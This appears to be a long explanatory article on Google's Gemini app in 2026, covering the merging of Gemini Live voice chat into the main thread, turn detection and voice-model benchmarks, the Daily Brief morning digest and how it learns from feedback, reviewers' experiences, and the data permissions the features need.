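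The last objection is that a polished page can hide mistakes. Google's instructions require the model to check facts by searching, but Leviathan and colleagues admit to "occasional inaccuracies". In Huang's results, at least 95% of the coded pages from every model ran properly after one round of repairs, but only 62% of Qwen3-14B's passed all the tests of whether the explanation was correct. Qwen3-14B is a small model, and the leading ones may do much better, but a beginner would find it hard to spot the wrong physics in a simulation that runs smoothly.

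Text can also be wrong, and fluent writing makes errors easier to miss. A simulation at least lets a knowledgeable user try an extreme value and see whether the result makes sense. But beginners seem to judge by appearance. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of charts made some with ChatGPT, and several said they trusted the charts because they looked clear, even when they had missed design flaws. One called a chart "very understandable", though that person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws each. Even when people noticed a problem, they could not always fix it, and 11 of the 16 attempts to clear up a cluttered chart failed.

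## Voice and typing in one conversation

Many people talk to the Gemini app instead of looking at on-screen features such as timelines and simulations. In May 2026, Google moved their spoken conversations into the ordinary chat.

### What Google merged

Gemini Live lets a user talk with the assistant for many turns without touching the phone. Now that Live no longer has its own full-screen mode, a user can type a quick question, talk it through and go back to typing in one thread. Android Authority's *Gemini deep dive reveals some major changes for the overlay* (2026) had reported in early April that Live no longer opened a new screen in a version Google was still developing.

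The merge is limited, because users still have to tap a separate Live button before they talk. Live is also only one of three ways to speak to Gemini.

| Way of speaking | How it starts | What the user gets | Change in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live | Tap the Live button | A spoken conversation | Google moved it into the chat |
| Dictation | Tap the microphone | A written prompt made from speech | Google rebuilt it to wait through pauses |
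| "Hey Google" | Say the phrase | Usually help with one request, such as setting a timer | None announced |

### How real-time speech works

Older voice assistants use a chain of three programs. A speech recogniser transcribes the user's words, a language model generates a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Developers can improve each program separately and read the text passed between them to find errors. But each step adds delay, and the transcript loses the speaker's tone, so the language model can't distinguish a cheerful "fine" from a resigned one.

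A native audio model takes in and produces sound directly. Such models generally divide sound into small units, much as text models divide writing into pieces of words, and predict the units of a spoken reply. They can therefore respond to how someone speaks as well as to the words. Google was bringing one of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, to Live by December 2025, according to its *Improved Gemini audio models for powerful voice interactions*.

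The app also streams sound, sending speech to Google while the user is still talking instead of waiting for a finished recording. Hu (2026) describes a speaking-test app that works this way in *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live — Great upgrade from 2.5*, a post on Google's developer forum. That app keeps one connection open for the whole session, sends 16,000 sound samples a second and receives 24,000.

Google's live translation model starts responding before the speaker has finished, according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. A conversational assistant usually has to wait, because the last few words can change the whole request.

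The assistant therefore needs turn detection, a way to decide when the speaker has finished. The simplest method combines a detector that separates speech from other sound with a timer that ends the turn after a set amount of silence. Google's Live service for developers can detect turns automatically, or developers can switch this off and mark the start and end of each turn themselves, as Hu does.

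Users can also interrupt the assistant. AI Engineer, a conference series, describes Google's March 2026 voice model as "full-duplex", meaning that sound can travel both ways at once, as on a telephone. By default, the model stops replying when the user starts speaking. Hu warns that if the microphone picks up the assistant's own voice from the phone's speaker, that can count as an interruption too. Echo cancellation reduces this problem by removing the sound the device is playing from what it records.

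Another difficulty is that people sometimes talk to someone else in the room. Google offers developers an option, still in preview, that makes the model respond only to speech directed at the device, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*.

### A pause in the middle of a sentence

Suppose someone takes two seconds to say "Remind me to call the clinic on", stops for 1.2 seconds to look at a calendar, and then says "Thursday". A silence timer set to 0.8 seconds would end the turn 2.8 seconds after the person began, before they say "Thursday".

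The voice model now in the app can start speaking in 0.39 seconds. If it takes that long after the timer runs out, its reply begins at 3.19 seconds, probably with a question about which day. When the user says "Thursday" at 3.2 seconds, the system treats the word as an interruption, stops the reply, and handles "Thursday" as a new request with nothing before it.

A 1.5-second timer would have waited through that pause. But the timer also runs after every finished sentence, so each reply would start after 1.89 seconds instead of 1.19. In ordinary conversation, the gap between speakers is often about a fifth of a second, so even the shorter wait is noticeable. A timer that suits a fast talker will keep cutting off someone who stammers or is speaking a second language.

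Words and tone are better clues than silence to whether a speaker has finished. A request rarely ends with "on", and a speaker's pitch often falls at the end of a statement but stays level in the middle. A native audio model receives both, but Google does not explain in its launch post whether Live uses them to decide when to answer.

Google promises in the post that people can "tap and talk through a complex idea" without the microphone cutting them off, but this seems to refer to dictation. Avoiding interruptions is easier in dictation than in live conversation, because the app can keep listening and does not have to reply quickly. Google appears to have published no figures on how often the old or new microphone cut people off.

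Google also improved dictated text in August by introducing Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which removes "ums" and "ahs" and lets people edit by voice, according to Android Authority's *Google rolls out Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to improve real-time dialogue* (2026). Google gives its word error rate as 4% on live speech and 2.6% on recordings. The rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so a 100-word dictated prompt would have about four errors on average. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the model is sometimes slow and may hallucinate, which in a transcript would mean adding words nobody said.

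### The voice models and their scores

When the redesign came out, Live ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which Google had released on 26 March. There is no sign that Google changed the voice model in May, so people who liked Live better in June were probably responding to the new interface.

Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), gives the model's specifications and test results. The model accepts sound, images, video and text and, despite the "Flash" in its name, is based on Gemini 3 Pro. Its context window, the material it can consider at once, holds up to 128K tokens (small units of text or sound). This is plenty for most conversations. Hu's sessions lasted up to 14 minutes and used no more than 7,000 tokens, about 5% of the window. Wu and Ding (2026) write in Google's launch post, also titled *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, that Live can follow a conversation for twice as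 long as before, but they do not give the length in minutes.

Google's best-known result for the model is 90.8% on ComplexFuncBench Audio, up from 71.5% for the previous model. The test measures whether a model can make a series of function calls, which are requests to other software, when later calls depend on earlier ones. The tasks involve booking travel, so a model might have to find out when a flight lands before it can book a car. But Google ran the test itself and used synthetic speech to turn written prompts into audio. This speech is much tidier than real speech, so the score is better evidence that the model can use tools than that it can follow a hesitant speaker.

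Audio MultiChallenge is closer to real conversation. The test, run by the AI-testing company Scale AI, measures whether a model can follow instructions, stay consistent and use earlier information over many turns, including when speakers interrupt, hesitate or correct themselves. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had the highest score on Google's chart, at 36.1%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Realtime 1.5 at 34.7%, but it was still far from handling this kind of conversation reliably.

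These scores also depend on how much the model reasons before it speaks, which developers can set. Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) gives results at the highest and lowest settings.

| Test | 3.1 Flash Live, high thinking | 3.1 Flash Live, minimal thinking | Previous model, high thinking | Previous model, minimal thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexFuncBench Audio | 90.8% | Not given | 71.5% | Not given |
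| Audio MultiChallenge | 36.1% | 26.8% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Big Bench Audio | 95.9% | 70.5% | 90.7% | 69% |

Big Bench Audio has 1,000 recordings with a question about each. The Decoder reports that the model took 2.98 seconds to respond on it at high thinking and 0.96 seconds at minimal. High thinking raised the score by about 25 points, but three seconds is a long silence in a conversation. At minimal thinking, the new model was hardly better than the old one on Big Bench Audio, and on Audio MultiChallenge it fell behind GPT-Realtime 1.5.

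Google's announcement gave the scores for high thinking but not the thinking level that the Gemini app uses. If Google set the app to reply quickly, users got a weaker assistant than the one that scored 36.1% and 90.8%.

Google has since replaced this model twice. In September it moved Live to Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (Li, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking powers Gemini Live, Gmail, & Keep*). On 2 December it began rolling out Gemini 4 Live, the current model.

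Gemini 4 Live starts speaking in 0.39 seconds, less than a third of the time 3.8 Live needed, according to McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*. It scored 79.6% on Tau Voice V2, about 14% better than its predecessor. The test's name suggests a spoken version of tau-bench, a family of tests in which an AI agent handles simulated customer-service requests. This result cannot be compared with the scores from March, and McNeal reports no Audio MultiChallenge score for Gemini 4 Live, so it is hard to tell whether Live copes better with people who change their minds mid-sentence.

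### Evidence from use

Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026), published on 11 August, reports that 63% of users speak to Gemini. The post does not specify which users or what period the figure covers, or whether it includes dictation and "Hey Google". If it does, someone who once asked for a timer could count the same as someone who talks to Live every day. Google gave no earlier figure, so the 63% cannot show whether the merge led more people to speak.

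According to the same post, one in five Live interactions "go beyond voice", with people using the camera or sharing their screen to solve a problem. An "interaction" could be a whole conversation or a single exchange. If someone has one conversation of 20 exchanges and uses the camera in one of them, that counts as one conversation out of one, but only one exchange out of 20. Google says these features are especially popular with students and people doing home repairs. That seems plausible, since pointing a phone at a leaking pipe is easier than describing the fitting.

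The few hands-on reviews of Live are favorable. Snyder preferred it to the main chat. The Android Authority reviewer who disliked the new plus menu thought Live might be the most impressive upgrade, because the old version had felt detached from the chat. Snyder took photographs for that review and may also have written it, so both opinions could come from the same person.

Developers who used Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in their own products have described faults that a short review could easily miss. In one of Hu's test sessions on 28 March, a user gave a full answer lasting about eight seconds, and the app signalled that the turn was over. The app's speech detector then mistook about two seconds of background noise for speech and sent it to the model. The model went silent for more than ten seconds. The user said "Hello" twice, but the model answered only after the user said "Yes".

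Two days earlier, Fortin and Schaeff (2026) wrote in *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* that the model was better at separating speech from noise such as traffic or television. That may well be true on average, and Hu's own detector partly caused the stall. But another team in the same forum discussion, using the older 2.5 model, had similar trouble with Google's automatic detection switched on. Its users sometimes had to speak one to three more times before they got an answer.

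Hu also found that after a long conversation, the model sometimes read information aloud instead of passing it silently to another program. This is a failure of function calling, on which the model scored 90.8%.

Hu still called the new model a great upgrade and released a product with it. These reports are also weak evidence of how often Live stalls in the Gemini app, which has its own audio software and now uses a newer model. Nobody seems to have published a stall rate for the app.

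### Voices, email by voice and new designs

At the May launch, Android Authority (2026) reported that the app was getting two new voices, Flare and Glow, in addition to the existing ten. Google also promised regional dialects "soon", but they took until December, when Gemini 4 Live added voices with local accents from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil. These voices may be a little less than Google promised, because a dialect also has its own words and grammar.

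Google made a larger change on 26 August, when it let people manage Gmail through Live. Joshi (2026), in *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live*, gives the example of a parent asking whether the children's school has sent anything urgent. Users can search and summarise their mail and star, archive or delete messages. They can also listen to their Daily Brief and hand longer jobs to Spark.

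Mistakes matter more when users can change their mailbox by voice, because the model may mishear a name and delete the wrong message. If it mishears a name in a question, the user gets an odd answer and can ask again. Joshi does not mention whether Live asks for confirmation before acting.

The same update let Live draw on past chats and connected Google apps if the user has turned on Personal Intelligence. They can then ask for "the recipe we talked about yesterday" without finding the old thread.

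In October, Google was testing a round, dotted button for Live. Oberoi described that button and another unfinished design, which had a moving waveform and a button that mutes Gemini's voice. The mute button would be the more useful change, because people could ask a question aloud and read the answer in silence.

### What is gained and lost in a shared thread

Speaking is easier for some things and typing for others. A person with a broken spreadsheet can explain the problem aloud, paste in the formula, and go on talking. Typing also helps with a surname or product code that the model keeps mishearing.

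Live has its own voice models, though the shared thread can also give the impression that one model is answering throughout. Free users' typed questions go to Flash-Lite, but their spoken ones now seem to go to Gemini 4 Live, since McNeal mentions no subscription requirement for it in the app. The same question could therefore get a better or worse answer depending on whether the user types or says it.

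It is hard to predict whether spoken or typed questions will get better answers. Gemini 4 Live belongs to a newer generation than the Flash-Lite models reportedly used in the free app, but a voice model has little time to process a question before the silence becomes awkward. Listeners also cannot skim, so someone comparing five phone contracts would probably do better to type and get a table. For a quick question while cooking, a short spoken answer is more useful. A test that put the same questions to the app both ways would help, but nobody seems to have published one.

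When a user talks to Gemini in public, such as on a train, people nearby can hear the questions and, unless the user has headphones, the answers. The merged chat protects privacy a little, since the user can type the sensitive part and speak the rest. The microphone may also pick up people who never chose to use Gemini.

The app also keeps a written record of spoken conversations alongside the typed messages. This is useful for a recipe or directions, but people tend to speak more loosely than they write, and someone who talks through a health worry on a walk may not expect a written record of it. With Personal Intelligence on, Live can also refer back to what the user said in earlier conversations.

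The transcript may also differ from what the user said. A native audio model responds to the sound itself, while the text in the thread comes from transcription, so a misheard word could appear above a sensible reply. Google is bringing Gemini 3.5 Transcribe to Live as well as to dictation. If it also removes hesitations from Live transcripts, a user who was unsure may seem more certain in writing than they sounded.

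## Daily Brief: how the morning digest is made, how it learns and how well it works

The Gemini app prepares Daily Brief each morning and sends a notification when it is ready. The user doesn't have to ask for it, unlike a response in an ordinary chat or a Gemini Live conversation.

### What goes into a brief

Before getting a first brief, users have to turn on Memory, which lets Gemini use past chats, and connect Google Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Docs. Daily Brief also has its own switch in the same settings, though Google says on its help page that the feature works automatically for eligible users.

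Google's overview page, *Daily Brief*, lists Gmail, Google Calendar and the user's Gemini chats as the digest's sources, but real briefs have drawn on others too. The Blaze's *Google's new daily helper knows all about you* (2026) describes one reminder based partly on an unfinished article in Google Docs and another that seemed to come from Chrome browsing history. A comedian's review in Creative Collaboration, *Gemini's Daily Brief replaced my morning routine* (2026), apparently reprinted from Android Police, also reports details that could only have come from Docs or Sheets. Google's help page says the most urgent items come "primarily" from the three listed sources, which leaves room for others.

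Google says the app makes the brief once each morning and that users cannot choose the time. Before the launch, Android Authority (2026) found a test version that ran some time after midnight and printed the time at the end, so that readers could tell which messages had arrived too late to be included. The brief does not change after it is made, so if a meeting moves at noon, the user still has the morning's version. Siddiqui (2026) complained about this in September in *Gemini Daily Brief could soon be actually useful all day long*.

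A brief has up to three sections. "Top of mind" lists things that need action soon. "FYI" has other items, usually with a date attached, according to Li. "Looking ahead" suggests next steps towards longer-term goals, which Gemini works out with Personal Intelligence.

PCMag's *Gemini's Daily Brief Tries to Make a Strong Case* (2026) gives examples of all three from reviewer Florence Ion's account. "Top of mind" flagged two Airbnb bookings for the same weekend and a possible double charge for YouTube Premium. "FYI" listed comics that were ready to collect and an annual phone plan that was about to renew. "Looking ahead" suggested going back to learning to DJ, which Ion had tried a few weekends earlier and given up. Past chats are a good record of what people were once interested in, but people rarely tell a chatbot when they lose interest.

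Each item has a "More" menu that shows its source. This is probably the most useful safeguard in the design, since a user who doubts a date can see where it came from. The brief also lets users open an email, draft a reply, set a reminder or add a calendar event. Some items have a button for a specific task. Android Central's *I finally found a Gemini feature I love* gives the example of a meeting about a product update, with a button that offers to brainstorm presentation ideas. Tapping it opens a new chat, and the user can export the result to Google Docs or turn it into a Gmail draft.

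### Six emails and two appointments

An invented example shows how much of the digest is summary and how much is judgment. Dana wakes up on a Tuesday with six new emails and two appointments that afternoon. Google has not published how Daily Brief chooses and orders items, so the last column of the table shows only one plausible result.

| What Gemini finds | One-line version | Place in the brief |
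|---|---|---|
| A budget meeting from 3:30 to 4:30, a dentist's appointment at 4:00, and an email from the dentist asking Dana to confirm | "Your dentist's appointment overlaps with the budget meeting, and the dentist is waiting for a reply" | Top of mind, first |
| An email from a school with a permission slip | "The slip for Friday's museum trip is due tomorrow" | Top of mind, second |
| An email from a car insurer | "Your policy renews on the 30th at $1,240, up from $1,080" | FYI |
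| A long email from a friend about the summer | "Sam suggests a week of hiking in August" | Looking ahead |
| A security alert | "Someone signed in to your account on a new laptop last night" | Left out |
| An advertisement from a shoe shop | "The sale ends tonight" | Left out |

The middle column is mostly summary. Dana can check the insurance line against the insurer's email. The line about the dentist goes beyond summary because neither calendar entry mentions the other, so Gemini has to compare the times to find that 4:00 falls between 3:30 and 4:30. Dana can still check this in a few seconds.

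Ranking begins in the last column. Nothing in the emails shows that a permission slip matters more than a $160 price increase. If Dana has been meaning to change insurers, the renewal belongs at the top. Leaving out the security alert is sensible if the new laptop is Dana's, but if it isn't, the alert is the most important message of the day.

The "More" menu helps with mistakes in the summary but not with omissions. If the brief gives the wrong date for the museum trip, Dana can open the school's email and find the right one. But the brief has no line to tap for the missing security alert, so Dana would have to read the inbox to find it, which Daily Brief is supposed to make unnecessary.

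Google says in its launch post that Daily Brief goes "far beyond a simple summary" by prioritising according to the user's goals. This is the more ambitious part of the feature and the hardest to check. Even a good ranking can be wrong for a particular person. Ion had forgotten about the phone plan, so that reminder was one of the more useful ones in that first brief, but Gemini put it under "FYI", after the comics.

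### CC and the earlier digests

Daily Brief grew out of CC, an experiment from Google Labs, which tests the company's early products. Google's *Help boost your daily productivity with CC* (2025) announced CC on 16 December 2025. Every morning, CC sent users an email titled "Your Day Ahead", based on their Gmail, Calendar and Drive and the wider web. The email could include draft replies and calendar links. People in the United States and Canada could join a waitlist, and paying subscribers got priority.

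CC was in some ways easier to steer than Daily Brief. According to Google Labs' *Get ahead of your day with CC*, users could reply to the morning email to correct a mistake, add a task or tell CC about themselves. They could also copy CC into an email thread and get a private summary. When Google moved the digest into the Gemini app, it replaced email replies with buttons and a chat about each item.

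Android Authority (2026) found that Google first called Daily Brief "Your Day" in test versions, which included an "Active goals" section. That section seems to have become "Looking ahead" in the released version.

The idea is much older than CC. Google Now, which launched on Android phones in 2012, showed cards with the weather, commute traffic and details of upcoming flights. Programmers designed each type of card in advance. This works well for flights, which all have a number and a departure time, but less well for a long email in which a teacher mentions that the children need wellington boots on Thursday. A language model can pick out that detail without a card type designed for it.

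Google tried again in 2025 with Daily Hub, a morning page on its Pixel 10 phones, and withdrew it soon afterwards. Android Authority's *I turned Gemini into a smarter Daily Hub alternative* (2025) called the early version "as useful as a wet piece of toast". Another reviewer at the site remembered it more fondly because it had suggested videos and scoring apps when a bowling league was about to start. The failure still harmed Daily Brief's reputation. The day after the May launch, an Android Authority writer (2026) liked the idea but already distrusted the product, and blamed Google for that.

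By then Gemini users could make their own digest. *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app* (Citron, 2025) announced a feature that could deliver a summary of the calendar and unread emails at a time the user chose. The Android Authority writer who missed Daily Hub wrote a long prompt instead, with sections for appointments, weather, traffic, news and football, and revised it dozens of times. The news sections were very good. But Gemini sometimes refused to fetch the calendar, repeated the same dinner idea for days, and reported no Premier League matches that weekend, then gave the coming Saturday as the next match date.

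Gemini selects what goes into Daily Brief, so it is much easier to start using than a home-made digest, where the user has to specify the contents. The Android Central reviewer was most impressed by not having to configure anything. But Daily Brief has no obvious setting for a user who wants the weather every day, which a home-made digest can include if the user adds it to the prompt.

Samsung's Now Brief, which arrived with the Galaxy S25 in early 2025, is a home-screen widget that changes through the day. Users choose categories such as weather, health and news, though most work only with Samsung's apps, and PCMag found no way to choose the news topics. ChatGPT Pulse, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, resembles Daily Brief more closely. It also works overnight from past chats, and users can connect their Gmail and calendar. But Pulse mostly researches subjects the user might like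 to read about, while Daily Brief concentrates on appointments, deadlines and unanswered mail.

### What "learning" means here

A digest learns from feedback if the user's response to one brief changes what later briefs contain. This can happen in two quite different ways.

Gemini could store a preference. If Dana marks a shoe sale as unhelpful, it might save a note such as "leave out shop advertisements" and give it to the model with the next morning's emails. This would not change the model or anyone else's brief.

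Google could also retrain the model, which means adjusting the internal numbers that determine its output. It would normally use data from many people, and the new version would serve everyone. Retraining is slow and expensive, so it is not a practical way to remove shoe sales from one person's brief by Wednesday.

Google's help page lists several ways to respond to an item.

| What the user does | What Google says it does | What remains unclear |
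|---|---|---|
| Presses "Helpful" or "Not helpful" | Guides how Gemini personalises the brief | Whether an unhelpful item was wrong, unimportant or already familiar |
| Marks an item complete | Shows progress and adjusts later recommendations | Whether the reminder helped or the job was already done |
| Dismisses an item | Shows progress and adjusts later recommendations | Whether to drop this one item or everything like it |
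| Chats about an item | Improves Gemini's understanding and personalises later briefs | Less, because the user can give a reason |

Google has confirmed that these responses affect a user's later briefs, but it has given different accounts of how quickly. The launch post says users can steer the brief "over time" with a thumbs up or down, while the overview page says it will "immediately adapt" for the next one.

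Google does not explain how the app stores what it learns. To change the next morning's digest, the app would almost certainly have to store a preference. It probably does so in Gemini's Memory, much as CC kept information separately from the inbox. Google invited CC's users to ask it to remember things and warns on the Labs page that deleting an email does not remove it from CC's memory.

Google Labs said that it did not use CC data to train Google's foundational generative models, but that promise applied to CC, which had separate terms from the Gemini app. In the Gemini app's privacy page, last updated in October, Google (2026) says more generally that it uses the data it collects to improve its services, including machine-learning technologies. It is unclear whether that data includes a "Not helpful" rating on a morning brief.

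It is also hard to tell how well the feedback works, because none of the reviewers describes pressing "Not helpful" and then checking whether similar items disappeared. A user could easily test this, for instance by rejecting every advertisement for a week and counting how many appear the next week.

### Ignored mail, work elsewhere and rare warnings

An inbox doesn't show whether someone forgot an email or chose to ignore it. Android Authority's *I wanted Gemini Daily Brief to be great* reports that the brief kept bringing up requests to review account sign-ins, which the reviewer had deliberately ignored. Two days in a row, the brief also suggested exploring the features of a Motorola phone that the reviewer was testing.

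One reminder about an unanswered email is reasonable, but by the third, a human assistant would probably have realized that the user didn't want more. Gemini may not treat a lack of response as feedback, since Google's list of signals includes only things that users actively do. The reviewer doesn't mention using the buttons, so the complaint shows that the brief started badly, but not that it failed to learn.

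Even after a clear "Dismiss", Gemini has to infer how broadly to apply it. Dana might dismiss a sign-in alert because it was about a new laptop, because alerts from that company are always false alarms, or because Dana never reads security messages. The narrowest interpretation would leave the next alert just as annoying, while the broadest would hide a real warning.

Preferences cannot make up for information the brief lacks about work done outside Google's apps. The Blaze's writer drafts articles in Google Docs but sends most of them to an editor through another company's messaging service. Within about a week, the brief was recommending research for articles the editor already had. The writer could have marked each article complete, but would then have had another to-do list to maintain.

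Missing information was only part of the explanation, though. The writer points out that the documents' dates and activity history showed when work on them had stopped. Gemini could have inferred that a story nobody had touched for five days was probably finished, or at least asked. If the writer told Gemini once, while chatting about an item, that articles go to the editor by message, it could then take a finished draft as a sign that the job was done.

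The hardest items to rank are those that are nearly always worthless but occasionally vital. Suppose one sign-in alert in 500 is a real break-in that would cost Dana $2,000. Dana also has a library book due, with a $1 fine if it is late, and the brief has room for only one of the two. If Gemini ranks items by how likely Dana is to find them helpful, it will show the library book. If it ranks them by expected loss, it will show the alert, because the alert's expected loss is $4 ($2,000 ÷ 500) and the book's is $1.

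The buttons collect information about whether an item was helpful, but almost none about how harmful it would be to miss one. After Dana has dismissed 20 false alarms, a system that follows only the feedback will hide the 21st alert, even if it is real. Google could prevent this by always showing certain kinds of message, such as security warnings and letters from a court, but it would then be forcing on users the sort of reminder that irritated the Android Authority reviewer.

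Daily Brief has caught some unusual items, including a paint recycling event that The Blaze's writer had completely forgotten and a double booking that could have been expensive for Ion. Successes like these are easy to notice, but a reviewer who relies on the brief will not know it left out an important email until something goes wrong, so omissions are probably under-reported.

### What reviewers found after using it

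Opinion of Daily Brief is more favourable than these cases might suggest. The reviewers used it for very different lengths of time, and each reported on only one account.

Ion was cautiously positive after first setting up Daily Brief, calling it much more helpful than Samsung's and Motorola's versions. The Android Authority reviewer, who had used it for a few days, thought it was not useful in its current state. It failed to rank tasks properly and repeatedly recommended trying more of Google's Gemini tools. The reviewer preferred Now Brief, partly because its information was better organised and it could sit on the home screen.

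Android Central's reviewer, who usually dislikes AI summaries, felt more organised in the mornings when using Daily Brief. The reviewer didn't say how long the trial lasted, but the article came out on 3 June, so the trial was probably about two weeks at most. The reviewer praised the layout and the follow-up buttons and mentioned no specific errors.

The comedian had been getting briefs for a few weeks. They helped with scheduling conflicts and unanswered emails, and one suggested working on marketing for an upcoming show. But they also confused the company that had hired the comedian to host an event with the company that owned the venue, attached addresses to the wrong places, and sometimes got the source of their information wrong.

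These errors did not worry the comedian much, because someone who already knew about the events could easily spot them. But a digest is most valuable when it mentions something the user has forgotten, which is also when the user is least able to spot a mistake. Someone who has forgotten where an event is will go to whatever address the brief gives, so it is worth opening the original email.

The Blaze's writer used Daily Brief for roughly two weeks and found it useful for the first few days, then "oddly empty", then useful again when it mentioned the paint. The writer concluded that it is useful "sometimes", depending on how much of a person's life goes through Google.

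Droid Life (2026) reports the longest use. Its writer started with CC at the beginning of the year, moved to Daily Brief, and was still reading it every day in September. This is some evidence that people still like these digests once they are no longer new. The writer calls it one of their favourite software features but gives no examples of items it caught or missed.

The disagreement may be partly due to how much of each person's work passes through Gmail and Google's other apps. The kind of mail probably matters too. Professional phone reviewers get many welcome messages for devices they will return in a month, so the Android Authority reviewer's inbox may have been unusually hard to sort. But technology writers are also more likely than most people to find the right settings and forgive early faults.

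A systematic test would measure both precision, the share of items in the brief that deserve to be there, and recall, the share of deserving items that get in. The Android Authority complaint is about low precision. None of these reviewers measured recall, which would require reading the whole inbox each day and marking what mattered before looking at the brief.

Recall matters more if people stop checking their mail. If Dana gets three important messages a week, a brief with 95% recall would miss about eight of the 156 she gets in a year. Dana might miss more than that on her own, but it is still a reason to keep checking the inbox. Google gives no figure for either measurement in its launch post, overview or help page.

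### Who can get it, and what has been released

Google dropped the subscription requirement in the United States in early September. Gangwar (2026) warned in *Google finally brings Gemini Daily Brief to free users* that the rollout was gradual, so some people with the right settings would have to wait.

Users must still be at least 18 and have a personal Google account, not a work or school one. The help page still lists English as the only language. Most of the reviews were written when only subscribers could use the feature. Google has not said which model writes the brief for free accounts, so free users may be getting a weaker version than the one reviewers used in May and June.

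There is no sign yet of a release outside the United States. In September the technology site tbreak reported that Google planned to add countries and languages but had not confirmed a date for the United Arab Emirates. Canadians could join CC's waitlist, but they were not eligible for Daily Brief.

People in many other countries may soon be able to use the Tasks agent instead. *How to make Gemini brief you every morning for free* (Komando, 2026) explains how to have Tasks prepare a daily work briefing. Google extended Tasks from six countries to 184 more markets in early December, though not yet to Europe, according to *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026). Users have to write the instructions themselves, as with the older scheduled actions, but they can choose what the briefing covers.

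Android Authority has found several more options for Daily Brief in unfinished versions of Google's apps. These are easy to confuse with features that are already available.

| Feature | Status |
|---|---|
| Source and feedback options for each item | Released |
| Asking Gemini Live to read the brief aloud | Released from 26 August 2026 |
| Free access in the United States | Released in September 2026 |
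| Text box for saying what to include or leave out | In app code in July; Google was still working on it in September |
| Shortcut to an audio briefing | In app code only |
| Brief on the Android lock screen | In app code only |
| "Refresh daily brief" button | In app code in mid-September, but not yet working |

The text box would bring back much of what CC's users could do by replying to an email. *Gemini Daily Brief could soon become much more useful and customizable* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a version in which users could type or say what they wanted, or choose a suggestion such as more calendar events, school updates or shorter wording. Gemini would then adjust the next brief. A user could write, for example, "never show me sign-in alerts from my test phones, but always show ones from my bank", a distinction they can't make with a "Not helpful" button.

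A refresh button would solve a simpler problem. If Dana's budget meeting moved to Thursday at nine in the morning, the brief would still show the warning about the dentist all day. Refreshing would let Gemini reread the calendar and remove the warning. Siddiqui got the refresh option to appear on the screen but could not get it to produce a new brief.

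## What the app may read, and the risks

Daily Brief can remind someone about a school permission slip only if the model can read their inbox. The model can then also read everything else in the inbox, and Google trains its AI on some of the information the model extracts.

### Personal Intelligence, Workspace and Memory

Before Google introduced Personal Intelligence, Gemini could search a user's mail only on request. Google tells users on its Workspace connection help page to mention email, documents or the calendar in every new chat where they want Gemini to look there. With Personal Intelligence on, the model determines whether past chats or connected apps would help with an answer, according to the feature's product page. Daily Brief goes further because it runs without a question from the user.

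Users can connect Workspace, Photos, YouTube and Google's Search services, which include Maps and Shopping. Daily Brief needs only Workspace, but a single switch controls access to all Workspace content. According to Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps*, this content includes Keep notes, Chat and Meet as well as mail, calendar and files. Someone who only wants warnings about clashing appointments therefore cannot share their calendar without also sharing their mail.

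When Memory is on, Gemini may use sensitive information that users have shared in past chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Users can ask "What do you know about me?" to see a summary of what it has stored, and they can correct or delete entries.

The app may also request access to more data than Daily Brief needs. In PCMag's May review, Florence Ion called the set-up "intense" and described requests for Photos and YouTube as well as Gmail, all of which she accepted except YouTube Music. Google doesn't list Photos or YouTube among Daily Brief's requirements, so users should be able to refuse both and still get a brief.

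### What "opt in" means

Google said in its launch post that Daily Brief would start once a user opted in, but says on its help page that the brief works automatically for eligible users. These statements can both be true, because eligibility depends on the Workspace connection and Memory. Users opt in to those permissions, and the brief then starts automatically.

The Workspace connection in turn depends on two settings that the Daily Brief help page doesn't mention. One is Keep Activity, which saves the user's chats and lets Google train on them. The other is a Gmail setting called "Smart features in other Google products".

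| Setting | Starting position | What happens when the user turns it off |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Activity | On for adults | Google stops training on new chats, unless the user sends feedback; Gemini loses Workspace, so the brief should stop |
| Smart features in other Google products | Not given on Google's Gemini help pages | Gemini loses Workspace, so the brief should stop |
| Google Workspace connection | Off until the user connects it | Gemini loses the mail, calendar and files, so the brief should stop |
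| Memory | On by default at its UK and European releases; unclear in the US | Gemini stops personalising with past chats, and the brief should stop |
| Daily Brief | On once the user is eligible | The brief stops, but the other permissions stay |

An American adult who has never changed these settings may only have to choose whether to connect Workspace. Keep Activity is already on, according to Google's help page about activity. Memory may be on too, since Google made it the default in Britain, according to its announcement *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

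Google describes a card that offers to connect all the apps, some of them or none. That choice is clear, but a user may have made it for a different reason, long before Daily Brief was available to them. For example, someone who connected Gmail over the summer to look up a hotel booking would have met the conditions for Daily Brief in September, when Google dropped the subscription requirement. If the feature works as the help page describes, a digest of their mail would then have started to appear each morning without any new decision from them.

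Google was more careful when it launched Personal Intelligence. It reset people's Workspace and Photos connections, so they had to agree again before Gemini could use the data in the new way.

Users can turn off Daily Brief in the Personal Intelligence settings, but to end Gemini's access to Workspace, they have to disconnect it under Connected Apps. They can also turn off Personal Intelligence for a single chat, but the next chat starts with it on. To remove a fact that Gemini has picked up from an email, a user must delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect Workspace. Otherwise, Gemini may find the fact again in the remaining chats or the mail.

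### What Google keeps, and what it trains on

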